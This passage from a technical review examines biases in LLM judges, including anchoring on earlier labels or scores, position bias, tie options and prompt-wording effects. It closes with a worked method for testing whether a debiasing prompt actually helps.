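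For the 222 messages that the classifier had mislabelled, the earlier label was the classifier's actual mistake. The warning helped less on these messages. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of messages that GPT-4.1 labelled correctly.

| Prompt | Classifier's errors (222), no label / wrong label | Classifier's successes (219), no label / wrong label | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
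| Plain | 48 / 25 | 167 / 150 | 40 |
| Chain-of-thought | 82 / 50 | 149 / 137 | 44 |
| Warning | 66 / 50 | 163 / 163 | 16 |

Across both groups, a wrong label reduced the plain judge's correct answers by 40 and the warned judge's by 16, so by this measure the warning removed about 60% of the loss. All 16 were among the messages the classifier got wrong. Chance could explain a net loss of 16 only if the judge's answers on more than about 64 of those messages had changed between correct and incorrect, and the published totals do not show how many did.

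A classifier's real mistakes tend to be plausible, which may be why they were harder to disregard than random labels. The plain judge made the same error as the classifier on 66% of these messages even without seeing the earlier label.

The test is also narrow. Its 441 messages all come from one company's system, and none of the classifier's 219 successes was a compliant message. Both this test and the summarisation test used only GPT-4.1, a 2025 model without built-in reasoning, so both results are weak evidence about current judges.

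### Why a warning might work on labels and fail on scores

Nobody has tested why the warning helped in one task and not in the other, so any explanation is conjecture. It may have helped with labels because a judge can check a label against a definition. Once the judge sets the earlier label aside, it can use the text of a message to decide whether the message advertises a prohibited product. The text of a summary doesn't determine whether it deserves 4.0 or 4.5, so a judge told to ignore the prior score has less to replace it with.

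Labels may also hide small effects. Suppose a judge favours the correct label by 70 to 30, and an earlier wrong label changes this to 55 to 45. The output label stays the same, whereas a score can fall by a few tenths under the same influence. This could explain why some bias went undetected in the compliance test, but not why the warning failed to reduce the shift in scores at all.

A more complete explanation is that the warning did the same thing in both tasks. It may have stopped GPT-4.1 from using the earlier score or label, but not from being influenced by knowing that an earlier evaluation existed. A notice that a text has already needed revision suggests that the text is flawed, which lowers its score. But knowing that an earlier evaluation exists doesn't favour any of the three labels, so it would have little effect on accuracy.

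The classifier's real errors fit this explanation less well, because the warned judge still repeated those errors more often when it saw them. A better test would show the warned judge a high prior score, such as 4.8. If the judge has stopped using the content of the earlier judgment, its own score should fall by as much as it does after a prior score of 1.0.

Other studies give mixed support for a division between labels and scores. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), the wording of a tool's description lowered models' ratings of how aversive a task was. Telling Gemini and Grok to treat that wording as cosmetic did not significantly reduce the effect in either model, which fits the idea that warnings fail on rating scales. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found that emotional framing hardly affected decisions governed by explicit rules, with or without an instruction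 to ignore it, so the rules alone may have been enough.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), however, cites work by Liu and Gao in which false assurances from an analysis tool made code-auditing models miss faults. Instructions did not reliably restore the models' performance, even though deciding whether code has a fault is closer to choosing a label than to giving a score. The same review cites Lee and colleagues, who found that judges often ignore a wrong reference answer. The influence of earlier information seems to depend on its form and on the task, and at most partly on the type of output.

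### Leaving the earlier judgment out

A prior score that is not in the input cannot affect the result, whether or not the model follows instructions. Kapetanovic and colleagues call omitting the score the direct safeguard when the workflow allows it. To do this, the software starts a new conversation for each judgment and passes on only the material and the criteria. It can keep earlier scores in a database for people to consult. For a final assessment of a job candidate, the model would receive the CV and the references, but not its own first impression.

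Clinical trials use the same principle when they keep assessors from knowing which patients received the treatment. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) applies it to LLM judges by having them rate the same answer twice, first "blind", with material from other models hidden, and then "informed", with that material visible. A developer can run the same comparison to test whether a piece of context affects the judge. *PACE* (2026), which presents an AI system for mathematical research, also uses blinding in its evaluation. GPT-6 Astra receives each submission in a fresh context, without other submissions, acceptance labels or human scores.

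Removing the earlier score may not be enough if the prompt still contains other traces of the first judgment. In the creative writing test, the revision notice alone lowered GPT-4.1's score from 5.00 to 4.80. The developer should also remove written reasons, since they can make a model less likely to change its verdict than seeing the verdict alone would. If the judge has to check whether a revision fixed a particular fault, the developer can describe the fault without giving the old score.

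Withholding earlier judgments also takes more compute when the material is long, because the model has to read all of it again for each judgment. And it makes a judge independent only of the judgments withheld. Two models with similar training can still make the same mistake separately, as GPT-4.1 did with most of the classifier's errors.

An earlier judgment is sometimes evidence that the later judge should consider. The earlier evaluator may have interviewed the candidate, run the code or had expertise that the model lacks. Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, had models rate 98 health research papers from 1 to 4, with and without a score from human specialists. The human score improved accuracy in all seven settings. For the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, accuracy rose from 63.9% to 84.4%.

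That is a best case, because the researchers measured accuracy against the same score they supplied. But the models were not simply copying that score, since the final rating matched it only 32% of the time when the researchers tried every score from 1 to 4 on each paper.

A judge should give more weight to an earlier judgment the more reliable it is. Suppose a classifier with three labels is right half the time, and its errors are split evenly between the other two labels. It then gives a particular label with probability 0.5 when that label is correct and 0.25 when it is not, a likelihood ratio of 2. The judge should therefore double its odds for that label if the classifier's errors are independent of its own. If both tend to make the same mistakes, the odds should rise by less. The random scores in the experiment with eight judges had a likelihood ratio of 1, so the judges should have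 given them no weight.

A developer can use an earlier judgment without showing it to the second judge, by collecting the two judgments separately and combining them with weights that reflect each one's reliability. Suppose one judge gives a text 3.0, a second would independently give it 4.0, and both are equally reliable. The combined score should be 3.5. If the second judge sees the first score and moves halfway towards it, it gives 3.5, and the average becomes 3.25. The first judgment then counts for three-quarters of the result instead of half.

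## Why the same prompt helps in one setting and fails in another

Asking for a justification had little effect on GPT-4o's order bias but roughly doubled GPT-5.2's. A warning kept an earlier judgment from biasing many of GPT-4.1's compliance labels but did not reduce the bias in its summary scores. These differences are partly predictable. Order matters most when little in the material favors either answer. A prompt's effect then depends on which position the judge favors, whether it can declare a tie, and what else the added words change.

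### Close candidates

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed 15 judges answers from about 40 models in different orders, collecting more than 150,000 evaluations across 22 tasks. (Their paper has the same main title as Soumik's, *Judging the Judges*.) The gap in quality between the answers strongly affected how often a judge contradicted itself, with more contradictions when the answers were about equally good. The length of the texts had little effect.

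Shi and colleagues estimated that gap from the judges' own verdicts. They calculated one model's win rate against another as the share of pairs it won in both orders plus half the share of ties and contradictions, then measured how far that rate was from 50%. If a model wins 70 pairs out of 100, loses 10 and gets contradictory verdicts on 20, its win rate is 80% and the gap is 30 points.

Contradictions pull the win rate towards 50%, so part of the result is built into this measure. If a judge contradicts itself on 60 of 100 pairs, the win rate can't be more than 20 points from 50%, even if the same model wins the other 40. Brocai and Becker's study of school texts avoids this problem because teachers rated the texts independently, and it also found far more contradictions on close pairs.

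*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* reports a test in which nearly all the pairs were close. Four models summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian, and the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length. Four judges then compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to name a winner each time. The researchers ran the test twice, first with the article before the summaries and then with it after them. The table shows how often each judge chose the first slot in both orders and how often it chose the second in both.

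| Judge | Article before summaries, first / second slot | Article after summaries, first / second slot |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% / 1.0% | 7.2% / 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% / 17.3% | 10.2% / 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% / 11.7% | 8.4% / 40.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.3% / 5.9% | 11.3% / 12.3% |

The verdict depended on the summaries' order in 24% of pairs for gpt-oss-120b at its best and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1 at its worst. In seven of the eight cases, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. Moving the article reversed DeepSeek's bias, from a strong lean towards the first summary to a clear lean towards the second. The study did not test warnings, but a warning against favouring the first summary would counter DeepSeek's bias in one layout and worsen it in the other.

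In this set, the pairs that produced contradictions were barely more similar in wording than the others. This is consistent with the effect of closeness, because almost all the pairs were near-paraphrases, so their similarity varied little. Summaries with similar wording can also differ in quality, since one wrong number can spoil a summary that otherwise matches the other.

### What a tie option changes

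An "Equal" option lets a judge avoid choosing between two summaries it can't separate. When the researchers added one, the judges picked the same slot in both orders less often in seven of the eight cases. But they often called a pair equal in one order and named a winner in the other, which is also a contradiction. Counting both kinds of contradiction, the verdicts from the two orders disagreed more often in six of the eight cases. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, same-slot verdicts fell from 27.1% to 12.8%, but another 26.4% of pairs were ties in only one order.

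With the article first, DeepSeek answered "Equal" in only one of the 1,200 pairs, but offering that option still raised its same-slot verdicts from 53.2% to 69.8%. Randomness is unlikely to explain the rise, because repeating an identical prompt in the other layout changed only about 4% of DeepSeek's verdicts.

The tie option worked better when combined with a step called reflection. The judge first analysed each summary separately, without naming a winner. It then read both analyses and compared the summaries on factual consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. Together, the two changes cut disagreement by 44% to 65%.

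That reduction is relative to a prompt that asked about the four criteria with neither change, and that prompt had made most of the judges less consistent. With the article last, it raised GPT-4o-mini's disagreement from 45.9% to 82.2%. Compared with the original forced choice, the full procedure lowered disagreement in seven of eight cases. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with the article first, where disagreement rose from 28.0% to 36.0%. This comparison is rough because the original prompt asked for one overall verdict rather than four.

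A lower rate of contradictions can also come from abstaining. The next table shows GPT-5-mini's results with reflection and the article last.

| Outcome across the two orders | No tie option | Tie option |
|---|---|---|
| Same summary wins both times | 65.5% | 13.2% |
| Same slot wins both times | 34.5% | 7.8% |
| Tie in one order only | Not possible | 19.9% |
| Tie in both orders | Not possible | 59.0% |

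With the tie option, same-slot verdicts fell by more than three-quarters because the judge chose a winner far less often. GPT-5-mini named a winner in both orders in only 21% of comparisons. In 37% of those, it picked the same slot both times, slightly more than before, so its remaining choices were no less biased. When GPT-4o-mini still chose a winner in both orders, it picked the same slot 42% to 51% of the time, about as often as coin tosses would.

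DeepSeek and gpt-oss did better. When they could declare ties, 7% to 21% of their remaining choices followed the slot, compared with 31% to 45% when they could not. This improvement doesn't show that either judge became less biased on any particular pair, because the ties may just have removed the closest pairs from the count.

A tie is often the right verdict on two equally good summaries. However, a judge that called every pair a tie would be perfectly consistent and useless for choosing between summaries. A test that allows ties therefore has to report how often the judge picks a winner, as well as how often it contradicts itself.

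Although the prompt included an instruction to use ties sparingly, the judges with reflection answered "tie" in 63% to 74% of individual comparisons. The number of ties also depended on reasoning effort, which is set outside the prompt. Under the simpler prompt with a tie option, gpt-oss called 12.7% of comparisons equal at low reasoning effort and 2.3% at high, in one run at each setting. A prompt tuned at one setting could therefore produce a different mix of ties and winners at another.

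### Hard items and the slot of the right answer

A judge also has little basis for choosing when it can't work out which answer is right. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested code judges on 5,352 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. A pair counted as hard if few strong judges had chosen correctly. The table shows how much more accurate Qwen2.5-Coder-3B (a small coding model) was, in percentage points, when the correct answer came first.

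| Task | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 11.7 | 17.9 | 20.1 |
| Repairing code | 14.7 | 15.0 | 23.0 |
| Writing tests | 19.1 | 25.5 | 26.0 |

The gap was largest on hard pairs in all three tasks. Another small judge from the same family, Qwen3-4B, favored the second answer instead. When it judged written code, the gap was almost zero on easy pairs but 12 points on hard pairs, so a developer who tested only easy pairs would have seen little bias to fix. Its results are less reliable because it gave a usable verdict in only 44% of cases.

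Zhao and colleagues then added short notes about the two answers. They planted these notes as cues, not to reduce bias, but the results show how an added sentence can interact with position. One note described the first assistant's tone as confident and constructive and the second's as hesitant and somewhat negative. Another described the first response as extended and highly detailed and the second as concise. The table shows Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's accuracy when it judged written code.

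| Note | Right answer first | Right answer second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% |
| First answer "confident" | 92.6% | 8.4% | 50.5% |
| First answer "detailed" | 30.4% | 72.1% | 51.2% |

The "confident" note made the judge choose the first answer almost every time, and the "detailed" note made it choose the second more often. Neither improved its average accuracy. But the "confident" note would appear to raise accuracy from 58% to 76% if the right answer came first in 80% of a developer's test cases, and to lower it from 48% to 25% if the right answer came first in only 20%.

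The "confident" note also made the judge more repeatable. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave the same verdict in two identical runs for 86% of the written-code pairs with the note, compared with 59% without a note. Repeating a test in the same order can therefore make a biased prompt look reliable.

The effect of a note depended on the task as well. A GPT model also judged the pairs, and one note attributed the first answer to a well-known coding system. When the right answer came first, this note raised the model's accuracy on repairs from 82.9% to 86.3% but lowered it on tests from 77.5% to 62.5%.

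To save money, the researchers reported the GPT model's results only with the right answer first, which makes its apparent gains hard to interpret. They suggest that prompts with an explicit reasoning structure improved its accuracy. But the note only described the first answer as containing step-by-step reasoning, so a stronger bias towards whichever answer came first would have produced the same gain.

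### Small changes in wording

The size of a bias can depend on details of the text even when its direction stays the same. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google, two documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and had it choose between them. Fitch used 13 word pairs and ten versions of the prompt. Each pair appeared with the documents in both orders and with the words swapped between them, so that any bias toward a particular word would cancel out.

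The model favoured the first document in all ten versions. If nothing else had favoured either word, the odds of choosing the first document's word would have ranged from about 1.2:1 to 2.4:1. On the logarithmic scale Fitch used, the strongest effect was about five times the weakest. That ratio is imprecise because there were only 13 pairs, but the confidence intervals for the weakest and strongest effects are far apart, so the variation is real.

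Fitch replaced neutral headings, such as "Document A", with headings that presented one document as an official guideline and the other as a recent team update. This change reduced the bias in some prompts and possibly increased it in another. The table gives the odds of choosing the first document's word when both documents used the same sentence.

| Sentence in both documents | Neutral headings | Descriptive headings |
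|---|---|---|
| Contains "is" directly before the recommended word | 1.6 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 |
| Does not contain that phrase | 2.4 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |

Fitch concludes that authoritative headings consistently reduce the bias, but the bias was lower with them in three of the four comparisons, including both in which the two documents used different sentences. In the fourth, where both documents used the same sentence containing the phrase, the bias rose, though not significantly. The two changes in the table differed significantly, so the effect of the headings depended on the sentence. The study covers one small model and a narrow set of words, and its documents conflict rather than compete on quality. Still, it shows that a developer can't assume a fix will keep working after an apparently harmless edit elsewhere in the prompt.

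Padolsey found similar sensitivity in LLM judges in tests for the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Eight models from 2025 or earlier chose the second of two responses about 61% of the time. Abstract labels such as "ID_123" reduced this preference by 4 to 7 percentage points. When the labels were "(A)" and "(B)", an instruction to "avoid any position biases" increased the models' preference for the second option by over 5 points. The same instruction had different effects with other labels. In one test where choices had been more balanced, it cut option A's share to 26.6%.

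DIGIT's account of a debiasing prompt that backfired probably describes these same tests, so it is not separate evidence. Padolsey gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so it isn't clear how much of each difference is due to chance.

When a judge scores several qualities at once, the order in which the scoring guide lists them can affect the scores. In Padolsey's tests, the average score for clarity was about 3.5% lower when clarity came last. One model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when that was the only criterion and 4 when it scored other criteria too. A detailed rubric, often recommended to make judging more objective, therefore adds another order to test. Asking about each criterion separately removes that order but requires more calls, and the scores may not match those from a combined rubric.

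### Side effects of a longer prompt

Added instructions can also interfere with the rest of the task. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* tested two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on three tasks with 30 cases each. One task was to extract information in a strict data format, and another was to answer questions from supplied documents and cite them. The table shows how many cases passed every automatic check before and after the researcher added a set of generic rules to the user's message.

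| Model | Extraction, before / after | Answers with citations, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 / 2 | 19 / 22 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 / 22 | 26 / 9 |

The same rules greatly improved Qwen's extraction but cut its score on answers with citations from 26 to 9. The checks looked for citation markers and expected terms, so Qwen's answers may not have become less accurate, but software that relied on those citations would have stopped working properly. Llama's gains were small and could be due to chance.

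Another prompt in the study gave general guidance while telling the models to keep to each task's required format. It raised Qwen's extraction score to 25 and Llama's to 29. Qwen passed 21 citation cases and Llama 16, still fewer than with the original prompt, though both declines are small enough to be due to chance. The study didn't measure order bias, but adding a debiasing instruction also changes a working prompt, so a developer who checks only whether the bias shrinks could miss a change in output format, leniency or accuracy.

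### Why success on one test set may not carry over

A prompt can have opposite effects on clear and close pairs, so its average effect depends on the proportion of each. Suppose a new prompt cuts contradictory verdicts from 10% to 2% on clear pairs but raises them from 40% to 45% on close pairs. In a test set with 90% clear pairs, contradictions fall from 13% to about 6%. In a workplace where 80% of the pairs are close, they rise from 34% to about 36%.

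The other conditions can also differ between test and use. The same step-by-step prompt left Qwen3-32B with little position bias in English but a strong one in Arabic. The effect of a change in procedure can vary too. Swapping the positions of the answers improved agreement with people on MT-Bench but lost correct verdicts on LLMBar's clear-cut pairs.

Choosing the best of many prompts also exaggerates its benefit. Suppose a developer tries ten prompts that all work equally well, and each measured result has a standard error of 2 percentage points. The best of the ten will look about 3 points better than their average by chance alone. That advantage will tend to disappear on new cases, so the winning prompt needs a second test on cases that weren't used to choose it.

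### A local check

A useful check uses mostly close cases from the actual task, because order influences these most and wrong decisions on them are hardest to notice. The developer can find them by asking people to pick out near-ties or by looking for pairs on which several models disagree. The check should also include a few clear cases with known answers, to show whether the prompt makes the judge less accurate.

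The judge then compares every pair in both orders, with and without the new instruction. Everything else stays the same, including the model version, labels, layout, tie option and reasoning setting. For 200 pairs, this takes 800 calls. If the workflow includes an interim judgment, the developer also has to run each combination with and without it, which doubles the total.

Running the old prompt a second time in the same order shows how much the judge's verdicts vary by chance. The researchers in the summary study repeated identical prompts and looked at cases where the judge named a winner both times. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict in about 2% of these cases, while gpt-oss changed its verdict in 12% to 15%. Without this comparison, a developer could mistake random variation for order bias or for an improvement.

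For each prompt, the developer should count four outcomes: the same answer wins in both orders, the same slot wins in both orders, the judge declares a tie in only one order, or it declares a tie in both. Same-slot wins should be counted separately for the first and second slots, because a prompt may reverse the judge's preference for one slot instead of reducing it.

Suppose the old prompt produces 60 contradictions in the 200 pairs and the new one produces 40. If 40 pairs became consistent and 20 became inconsistent, the net gain of 20 is about 2.6 standard errors (20/√60), so the new prompt probably helped. But the judge still contradicts itself on a fifth of the pairs, and the developer must decide whether that is acceptable for the task. If the number of pairs with a consistent winner also fell, some of the gain came from the judge abstaining.

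The developer should repeat the whole check after every model update, including the runs without the added instruction. A new model may have the opposite bias or perform better without the instruction.
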